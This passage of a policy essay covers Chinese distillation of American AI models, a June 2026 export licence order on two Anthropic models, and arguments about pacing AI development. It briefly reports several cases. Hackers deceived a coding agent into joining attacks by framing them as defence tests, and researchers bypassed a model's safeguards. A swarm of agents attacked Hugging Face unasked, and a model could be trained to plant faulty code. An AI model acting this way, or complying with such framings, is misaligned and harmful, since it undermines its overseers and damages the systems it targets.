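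| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH but does little better on GPQA than the 25% it would get by guessing. A small model can learn a method, but it can't store as many facts as a large one. So a student that looks strong on a few popular tests may be weak elsewhere, as DeepSeek's V4 Pro was when the US government tested it.

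A student model can learn little from copying that its teacher cannot do. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, adds that developers mostly use copied data as a starting point and that the big gains come from later reinforcement learning. The student's developer therefore still needs its own training tasks, engineers and chips.

Anthropic says that its models' safeguards do not pass to the student. A laboratory that wants coding and reasoning skills collects solved problems, so the student sees few cases in which the teacher refused a dangerous request. Anthropic also says it found in its own experiments that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even if the copied exchanges contain little about either. A Chinese developer can add its own safeguards separately.

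### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI has complained of distillation since early 2025. The first detailed public account was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. Anthropic, which does not sell its Claude models in China, said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Most requests concerned coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and respond to politically sensitive questions in ways Chinese censors would accept.

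In September Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusation to seven laboratories and much larger numbers:

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
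| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | |

These are minimum figures for what Anthropic observed, and they do not measure how much training data each company obtained. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering work.

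According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. One user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese armed forces, believed he was using Moonshot's Kimi when he uploaded surveillance records of a person in Chengdu. If Anthropic is right, Beijing has its own security reason to stop the practice, because Chinese military data reached an American company.

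According to VOA, OpenAI says it disrupted an effort to extract reasoning it keeps private, and links part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Google describes attempts by "researchers and private sector companies globally" to copy Gemini, so the practice is not limited to China.

On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint notice. According to MeriTalk, they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of taking billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. They also judged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech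 Giants at Odds* (2026). American intelligence agencies normally use "likely" for a probability of 55% to 80%. Knowing about a campaign is also a much weaker accusation than directing it.

### The evidence and the denials

Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The most persuasive detail is that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release, when MiniMax had not yet released the model it was training. Ordinary customers also switch to new models, but hundreds of accounts asking similar questions would not usually switch together.

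Outsiders cannot inspect the records behind these claims, and Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with the accused companies and has long supported export controls. It argues that people wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed, when that progress depends partly on American models. Anthropic's interest does not make the accusations false, and OpenAI and the US government have made similar ones, though the government probably relied in part on the companies' data.

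According to the Hindustan Times article, Chinese models resemble American ones in measurable ways and sometimes call themselves Claude or ChatGPT. But the internet is full of chatbot text, so a model could pick up such habits without deliberate copying. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* relies on Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe copying the reasoning of leading models. Many are by researchers linked to the armed forces or the defence industry. These papers show that Chinese researchers are interested in the method, but not that Moonshot or Alibaba used it on Claude.

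China's government calls the accusations "unfounded" and says many AI companies use distillation. It accuses the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", The Korea Times reports. Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation, according to VOA.

Moonshot's answer could correctly explain K3's improvement over its predecessor and still not rebut Anthropic's claim. A better architecture makes training more efficient whatever the training data contains, and a company can change its architecture while also copying another model's answers. Some of the exchanges Anthropic counted took place too late to be used in training K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July.

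### How many months distillation is worth

According to the Institute for Progress, America's 16-fold advantage in compute should give it a 13-month lead, but the measured gap is about six and a half months. The institute attributes about half of the difference, a little over three months, to distillation.

The step from 16-fold to 13 months depends on how fast compute and methods improve. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling counts as 3.25 months, which implies that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. That is plausible. If developers quadruple their training compute every year and better methods triple what each unit of it achieves, growth is twelvefold and a 16-fold advantage is worth 13.4 months. Changing one input at a time gives these results, in months:

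| Change to the estimate | Lead expected from compute | Actual gap | Made up by China | Half of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| American compute advantage is only 8-fold | 9.8 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Effective compute grows 8-fold a year | 16 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| American models are two months older than their release dates suggest | 13 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

The 8-fold case is possible because nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought into China. ChinaTalk makes the two-month adjustment for models that American laboratories have finished but not released. So even if "half" is right, distillation's share ranges from under two months to almost five.

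The choice of one half is the hardest step to check, because checking it would require training the same Chinese model with and without American answers. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, for everything a developer gains by following close behind a leader, including methods that American laboratories have already shown to work, cheaper access to the same training tasks, published research, conversations between researchers, and espionage. Some of the lost lead has nothing to do with following. DeepSeek's own engineering made V3 cheaper to train, and Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that distillation did "not fully explain" Chinese progress.

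Other estimates are higher. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, Hindustan Times reports. If the gap is now three to six months, that would add nearly three to six more. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for a given level of ability several times over, but probably not tenfold. If that means three to five times, distillation would save five to seven and a half months at the institute's rate, leaving little or nothing to credit to China's own research.

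Epoch AI's figure is probably too high for this purpose. Epoch AI calls its evidence patchy, and part of that evidence comes from Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed rivals of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Olmo's developers also used methods other than distillation, so the sixfold reduction is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. About three months seems the best estimate, and six months is near the top of the plausible range.

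Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1 into a smaller model, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. At MiniMax's number of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to more than a trillion tokens. Copying a frontier model's whole range of skills takes far more text than copying R1's, but Alibaba's volume suggests that it had enough.

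The volume of distillation is a poor measure of its benefit, however. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that distillation helps a lot with skills that a laboratory has not yet learned to train and less with others, and that most of its use is for routine work such as cleaning data. The Zyphra researcher thinks Chinese laboratories could pay Chinese experts to write similar material, and copy mainly because it is cheaper. If so, losing access to American models would make their progress slower and more expensive but would not stop it.

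Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites two explanations for the ban. The Information reported that ByteDance wanted to avoid provoking the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased Zhang as saying that a company copying Claude could keep closing the gap but was unlikely ever to overtake it.

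### Theft, breach of contract or common practice

Anthropic accuses the laboratories of breaking its terms of service, and Google says that distilling Gemini without permission breaks its terms too. That makes unauthorised distillation at least a breach of contract. An American company can close the accounts and sue, but it would struggle to collect damages from a startup in Beijing.

Distillation is hard to call theft under American law. Copyright protects human authors, so a model's answers are probably not copyrighted. Federal trade secret law allows reverse engineering but forbids misrepresentation, so a claim would depend on how a laboratory got access to the model and what it took. Answers that any paying customer can read are hardly secret, but the reasoning that Anthropic and OpenAI withhold is more likely to qualify as a trade secret.

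Chinese officials are right that distillation is common, and the Zyphra researcher says his own company trains on other models' outputs. American laboratories also built their models on other people's work, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case (Fortune, 2026). The comparison weakens Anthropic's moral position more than its legal one, because fraud is illegal regardless of how the account is used.

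The Straits Times points out that a compromise would need an agreed definition of improper distillation, as well as ways to gather evidence and confirm a violation. One option is to define it as distillation without permission. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses permission to distinguish "authorized" from "adversarial" copying. This definition would favor the leading American developers that the forum represents. Chinese companies that publish their weights generally allow others to train on the outputs, so American companies would give up almost nothing, while Chinese ones would lose access to Claude and GPT.

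A definition based on fraud would be easier for Beijing to accept, because China punishes fraud too. But it would not cover a laboratory that bought copied conversations from a reseller, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. Scale is a poor test by itself, since a large software company can legitimately send millions of requests.

Confirming a violation would be harder than defining one. The best evidence is in the accuser's records, which contain other customers' private data, and Chinese officials would have little reason to trust an American company's summary. A neutral laboratory could compare the two models, but it would have trouble telling whether the student's developer had copied the other model deliberately or had just gathered chatbot text from the internet.

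### Washington's response, and the companies'

On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish foreign companies that distil American models without permission, according to CNAS (2026). The next day Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns in a White House memo. He promised to share information with American companies and help them build defences, but the memo imposed no penalties. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese laboratories.

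Just Security published a proposal for escalating penalties, including the Entity List and financial sanctions. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends that the government link distillation to access to advanced chips. The Entity List has a clear weakness against distillation. Zhipu has been on it since January 2025, yet Anthropic counted Zhipu's 3.4 million exchanges 17 months later. A listing also adds little when Anthropic already refuses to sell to Chinese companies, and the three chip bills due to go into the defence bill concern hardware.

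Helen Toner (2026), who heads CSET, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that some countermeasures against distillation could backfire. Strict identity checks, for example, could push honest foreign customers towards free Chinese models. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argued that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before adding restrictions.

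The companies have probably done more than the government so far. Anthropic now shows customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning, requires some to verify their identity and charges for requests that Claude refuses as suspected distillation. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic says such measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though the effect may not last, and could cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue. Its willingness to risk that loss is some evidence that it takes the problem seriously. But even a 99% cut would have left Alibaba with more than 10 billion tokens, over twice the number needed to distil R1.

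Kyle Chan told VOA that these defences should affect Chinese laboratories sooner than the new limits on rented chips, because developers use copied data mostly in the late stages of training, when they improve a model between major releases. If distillation narrows the gap by about three months, Chinese releases in early 2027 should fall about that much further behind. After that, the chip limits will also start to delay the next generation of models, so researchers will have trouble separating the two effects.

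## The June 2026 licence order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, and the order remained in force for 18 days. Before the order, American export law had applied to AI mainly through controls on chips, with one exception that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced.

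### The 2025 category for weights

That exception was part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, it covered models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Exporters would have needed a licence to export to any country, and BIS would have presumed denial for all but a short list of allied countries. The category also covered weights that a foreign company trained abroad on controlled American chips.

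BIS exempted published weights. To deal with closed models that were no better than published ones, it also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than the largest published model. Closed models built on published weights were exempt too, unless the extra training exceeded 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher. The limit therefore depended on what others published. If a Chinese laboratory had released weights trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, American companies could have exported any closed model below that figure without a licence.

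BIS believed no existing model met the threshold when it wrote the rule. The category was still in the federal code in June 2026, but the Commerce Department did not rely on it when writing to Anthropic.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier. They share an underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

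Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. BIS had used the same kind of letter to stop the sale of Nvidia's H20. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the department uses such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, does not publish them and often follows them with public rules. It calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

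Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A BIS regulation also lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick gave that risk as the reason, according to a Reuters report relayed in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026).

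Chinese state hackers had already used an Anthropic model in cyberattacks, which the company detected in September 2025. They got its coding agent to take part by presenting the attacks as tests of defences. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) say in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the agent carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded, though the agent also produced false results that the hackers had to check by hand.

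The immediate cause of the order was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Fable 5 found several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and several older American models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

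If those tests are right, the order could not have kept this ability from China, since a Chinese company already had it. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they cover only what Amazon found. The government may have worried more about what a better bypass would unlock, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a bypass that worked across a wide range of attacks, despite thousands of hours of testing.

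A restriction on foreign users was still an odd remedy. Anyone who learned the method, including an American criminal, could have used it. Anthropic also already refused to sell to customers in China. The hackers of 2025 had deceived the model, and a licence requirement does little to stop people who lie about their identity or activities.

### Eighteen days, and the terms of return

The order applied immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It could be sure of complying only by disabling both models for everyone. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

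The department relaxed the order on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5. He did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. According to Fortune (2026), he said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

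Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to restore the restrictions if the company broke those commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to major new models and their safeguards, and to set aside computing power for government research.

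Anthropic also made a smaller technical change, training a new classifier that blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. That makes it hard to argue that the new classifier alone made an unacceptable risk acceptable. The commitments about future models probably mattered more to the government.

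OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, without a public order. Three weeks earlier, Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system in which developers offer their strongest models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, and the letter to Anthropic gave developers a strong reason to volunteer.

No court ruled on the letter. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it (The Next Web, 2026). The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

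### Why a model is harder to control than a chip

A government can restrict who receives the file containing a model's weights, or who may use the model on the developer's computers. The 2025 rule covered the weights. The June letter also covered use, which affected far more people because Anthropic's customers never receive the weights.

| | Chip | Weights | Use through the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
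| What the customer gets | A physical good | A file | Mostly text |
| Cost of one more | Tens of thousands of dollars | Almost nothing | Computing time |
| Can the supplier cut off the customer later? | Not usually | No | Yes, within hours |
| American control | Since October 2022 | January 2025 to November 2026, never enforced | Two models, 12 to 30 June 2026 |

The June order was far more disruptive than any chip rule because access to a hosted model is the easiest of the three to cut off, and the supplier can do it on a Friday evening.

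The order also affected Anthropic's own laboratories. Under American law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export", so for two weeks Anthropic's foreign employees could not lawfully use the model their company had built. The 2025 rule had avoided part of this problem by exempting some permanent employees. American institutions employ many Chinese-origin AI researchers, so a long order of this kind would have slowed American AI development.

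The order's legal basis was also weak. BIS had treated remote use of software much like rented chips, not as an export. Mayer Brown dates that advice to 2009, 2011 and 2014 and notes that companies have relied on it since. The letter required a licence for every foreign person worldwide, but the military-intelligence regulation applies to particular countries. In November BIS took a somewhat safer approach to rented chips by attaching its conditions to the hardware. WilmerHale reports that BIS also gave itself a new power to tell individual companies by letter that they need a licence to supply a particular data centre.

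### How allied governments reacted

The order applied to Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan as much as to China. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) says that these countries share intelligence with Washington and that French and German intelligence agencies now work with European AI companies. Martindale's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (2026) reports that European and Canadian leaders were alarmed that American regulators could cut off projects arbitrarily.

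The European Commission's public response was more restrained. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and called the episode another reason to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty. He also said the underlying security problem was shared.

European researchers disagree about what to do. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich calls for joint investment on the model of Airbus, the European aircraft maker. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot match models like Fable 5 and should secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by the threat of trade measures. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen says that Europe lacks, among other things, large data centres and enough electricity, and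 that the French developer Mistral has fallen far behind.

Röttger is probably right about the cost, but a contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, when the company had to obey the US government. Woodward and Rogoyski note that allied customers lost access without any contractual remedy. A useful guarantee would have to come from Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiating for one while also running models on domestic computers, pooling resources with neighbours and keeping open-weight models as a fallback. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the American order gave allies a reason to rely more on China.

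### China's restrictions

China seems to be moving in a similar direction, though the public evidence is thin. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, writes that Beijing is moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed and available only to approved users. Chinese officials fear that the United States could use such models to attack Chinese networks. They already review AI services before release to control content, and could adapt that system.

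MacCarthy wrote this in mid-July. On 27 July Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, then the strongest Chinese model, so any such requirement was either not yet in force or did not apply to K3. Alibaba has kept its largest new model closed, but it also has a commercial reason to do so. A general ban on publishing would cost Chinese developers many of their foreign users.

Beijing has not approved any American model for use in China, but MacCarthy says the authorities tolerated researchers and company experts who used them through foreign intermediaries. The authorities have now told Chinese users to uninstall and avoid Anthropic's models, alleging security flaws that allow American surveillance.

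Beijing has some reason to worry, at least about where the data goes, if Anthropic is right that Moonshot passed a customer's surveillance records to Claude. Chinese programmers who follow the advice would lose one of the best coding tools, and laboratories that follow it would lose a source of training data. Beijing would then be doing part of what Washington wants. Anthropic's count of DeepSeek's exchanges in July suggests that at least one laboratory was slow to comply.

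### American restrictions on Chinese models

The Defense Department and other American agencies already ban Chinese models from government systems. Several state attorneys general want Congress to extend the ban to all government devices, as it did with TikTok, and two House committees are investigating the security risks. The State Department has told its embassies to warn other countries about Chinese models.

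None of this stops a private American company from using a Chinese model. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese AI, told MacCarthy's readers that an executive order might do so through federal purchasing rules, a restriction on technology supply chains, emergency economic powers or a ban limited to critical infrastructure. In July MacCarthy expected some form of ban unless policy changed.

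A ban on Chinese open models would be expensive. They account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, according to the analyst Paul Kedrosky. That share probably overstates their importance in the wider economy, because many companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and don't appear in OpenRouter's figures. Still, the Chinese models' users include Perplexity, an AI search company, and Harvey, which makes software for lawyers.

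The strength of the security argument depends on how a company uses the model. Chinese authorities can demand documents that the company sends to a service run from Beijing, but not those it processes on its own servers. Even if the company runs the model itself, the developer could have trained it to write faulty code in certain situations, which is hard to detect by examining the weights. That risk is a good reason to keep such models out of power stations and defence systems, but a weak reason to stop an online shop from using them for customer service.

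MacCarthy suspects that protecting American AI companies may be part of the appeal, as it was with the tariffs on Chinese electric cars. He proposes instead that independent auditors test every powerful model, wherever it comes from, for cyberattack, bioweapon and loss-of-control risks. Cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face would then host only certified models. The tests could measure what a model can do, but certifying an open model's safeguards means little because users can remove them.

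### A lead, a security interest, or neither

The June order probably did little for the American lead. It closed Fable 5 to Chinese laboratories for 18 days, but they could still reach Claude Opus 4.8 through the same false accounts. A permanent order might have reduced copying by forcing stricter identity checks, but with a loss of foreign revenue and foreign staff. Anthropic later introduced some identity checks without being ordered to.

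The case for a security benefit is better, but it depends on who else can get something similar. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this by assuming that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate, λ, each year. The chance that a group has found one after t years is then

1 − e^(−λt)

and its average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain free software. After a year of withholding, the adversaries have a 61% chance of having a substitute and the defenders 50%. Restriction would then have delayed the defenders more.

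These rates are assumptions. Each of the four release policies in Commey's model comes out best under some values, and Commey does not conclude that publication is better. Withholding a model delays petty criminals most, because they have almost no route to a substitute. It delays military intelligence services least, and Washington cited those services to justify its order.

A middle course is to give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. In Commey's model, this works only if they finish their repairs before an adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. If the public release comes after six months and adversaries search at the baseline rate, a defender whose repairs take three months on average has about a 74% chance of finishing in time. If repairs take a year on average, the chance is about 32%. On this reasoning, a government that wants the security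 benefit should focus more on speeding up repairs and less on checking users' nationality. The June order also switched off Mythos 5, which left the defenders without it for two weeks.

None of these measures can control weights that a developer has already published. An American ban could remove Chinese models from government offices and large hosting sites, but a programmer could still download one from a foreign site, retrain it slightly and give it another name.

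Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fit on a hard disk costing a few hundred dollars. Running the model takes at least 35 H100s just to hold the weights in memory. Under the November rule, a Chinese company may rent more than 20 times that many at one foreign site before the provider needs a licence.

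## The proposal to keep a lead over China in order to slow down

American officials usually defend controls on chips and models as a way to win the contest with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the controls another purpose. He argues that American companies should improve their models more slowly for the sake of safety, but can do so only while they are ahead of China, so a longer lead would let them be more cautious.

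### Why Amodei wants to slow down, and why he wants a lead first

Amodei says two developments changed his mind. First, since about the summer, AI systems have done much more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He fears it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

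He thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He says researchers can learn much from today's models, and that "an extra year or two" of study before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the danger.

His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company with the access of an employee, as some bank supervisors do. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for its competitors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, which they could not safely do without a waiver from antitrust law. Governments would also seek agreements with China, at four levels that run from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*

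Amodei writes that a slowdown among democracies, before any agreement with Beijing, will be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", because Chinese projects would pull ahead if it lasted longer. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would extend it by restricting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protecting models better against theft, and acting against unauthorised distillation. Anthropic had already argued that such measures could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028 and avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck race".

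Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, and he wants Washington to negotiate with China while "holding the line on export controls". He says the right choices can make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The objection matters because a delay is worth having only if researchers can use it to make models safer.

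Amodei's company stands to gain from parts of the plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race Amodei wants to slow, is preparing to go public, and has described a $30 trillion market to investors. A common speed limit would make it harder for weaker companies to overtake Anthropic, and a crackdown on distillation would protect its main product. But the fastest company also gives up the most by slowing down, and Amodei says Anthropic has at times sacrificed revenue and much of its commercial lead for its mission. Outsiders can more easily check whether the lead is long enough for the plan than weigh these motives against each other.

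### How much delay a lead can buy

Suppose Chinese developers are L months behind and keep improving at their old pace, while American companies slow to a fraction r of theirs. The Americans then lose 1 − r months of progress every month, and the Chinese catch up after

L ÷ (1 − r) months

If the Americans slow to half speed, the Chinese catch up after 2L months, or after 4L months if the Americans slow to three-quarters speed. In both cases the Americans are by then L months behind their original schedule, so a gentler slowdown spreads the same delay over a longer period.

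Epoch AI's method puts the American lead at about six and a half months. If American progress slowed to half speed, Chinese models would catch up after 13 months, or after 17 if the lead is eight and a half months, the estimate ChinaTalk prefers. By then American models would have been delayed only by the length of the lead, which is less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants. A full year's delay would leave American models about five and a half months behind on the first estimate and three and a half on the second.

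Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead". That cannot be right if China keeps its pace, because any slowdown would reduce the lead.

Recursive self-improvement could shorten the time further, so the lead would offer the least protection in the case Amodei fears most. If Chinese developers also automated their research and doubled their pace while the Americans ran at half speed, a lead of 6.5 months would last only 4.3 months.

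### What changes if China follows closely behind

The calculation is too pessimistic if Chinese progress depends on American progress. Suppose a share c of China's pace comes from following American models, so that any American slowdown slows Chinese developers by c times as much. They then catch up after L ÷ ((1 − c)(1 − r)) months, and the largest total delay is L ÷ (1 − c).

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American companies closely. If the American companies stopped completely, the Chinese laboratories would need about 13 months to pass them, which corresponds to a c of one half. On the more cautious assumption that following shortens their lag by only about three months, c is about a third. The table gives the results in months.

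| Lead now | Share of China's pace that depends on following | Largest total delay | China catches up if the American pace halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | None | 6.5 | 13 |
| 6.5 | A third | 9.8 | 19.5 |
| 6.5 | Half | 13 | 26 |
| 8.5 | None | 8.5 | 17 |
| 8.5 | A third | 12.8 | 25.5 |
| 8.5 | Half | 17 | 34 |

A one-year delay fits within the lead in three of the six cases, and a two-year delay fits in none. ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think, and that the United States could regulate without waiting for an agreement with Beijing. The table supports this for a short slowdown.

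How companies slow down also matters. By the Institute for Progress's figures, each permanent halving of their compute would shorten their lead once, by about three and a quarter months, rather than halve their speed. Companies could also finish models as quickly as before and hold them back for testing. Chinese laboratories would then wait longer for new models to learn from, so the balance might hardly change. But holding models back does little about the danger that worries Amodei most, which arises inside the companies before release.

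By the same arithmetic, parts of his plan overlap. If American companies prevented all copying, China would fall back to about 13 months behind, but its pace would no longer depend on theirs. They could then delay by 13 months, the same total as with a lead of six and a half months and half of China's pace depending on following. Blocking copying is safer than relying on a guess about c because it gives the Americans a wider margin from the beginning, but it doesn't increase the total delay.

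Chip controls could add to the lead by slowing China's own progress. At one doubling every three and a quarter months, the United States would need roughly 170 times as much compute as China to cover a two-year delay. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* puts American compute in October 2026 at more than 30 million H100 equivalents. China had around a million in chips of its own design and could reach nearly another million in foreign data centres, so the ratio is about 15 to 1. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2028, but Chinese developers will not depend only on Huawei while they still have American chips.

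Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, interviewed for *The Lithography Lever*, wants to go further and stop sales of immersion lithography machines to China. China imported about 90 a year in 2024 and 2025, and he thinks that at this rate it could approach or reach parity with the United States in making AI chips within a decade. This is a good reason to use a ban to protect the American lead in the 2030s, but a ban would do much less to support a slowdown in 2027, because a machine bought next year would make its chips over many later years. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, doubts that controls can secure lasting leadership at all, and would combine narrower restrictions with investment in American innovation.

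### Whether any lead would feel large enough

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, asked people in Washington who wanted a larger lead before any slowdown how large it would need to be, and none had a clear answer. A plausible answer is a lead as long as the planned delay, plus a margin for errors in measuring the lead. Qian thinks people do not look for such a number because they act out of fear of China, which benchmarks do little to calm.

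80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts". Someone who believes this won't give up any of that lead for safety, and would probably say that every month counts even with a lead of 15 months.

Qian argues that several supposed Chinese advantages make the lead feel smaller than it is:

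- On talent, people cite researchers who have returned from the United States, such as Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. Qian replies that researchers from China made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. Leading Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.
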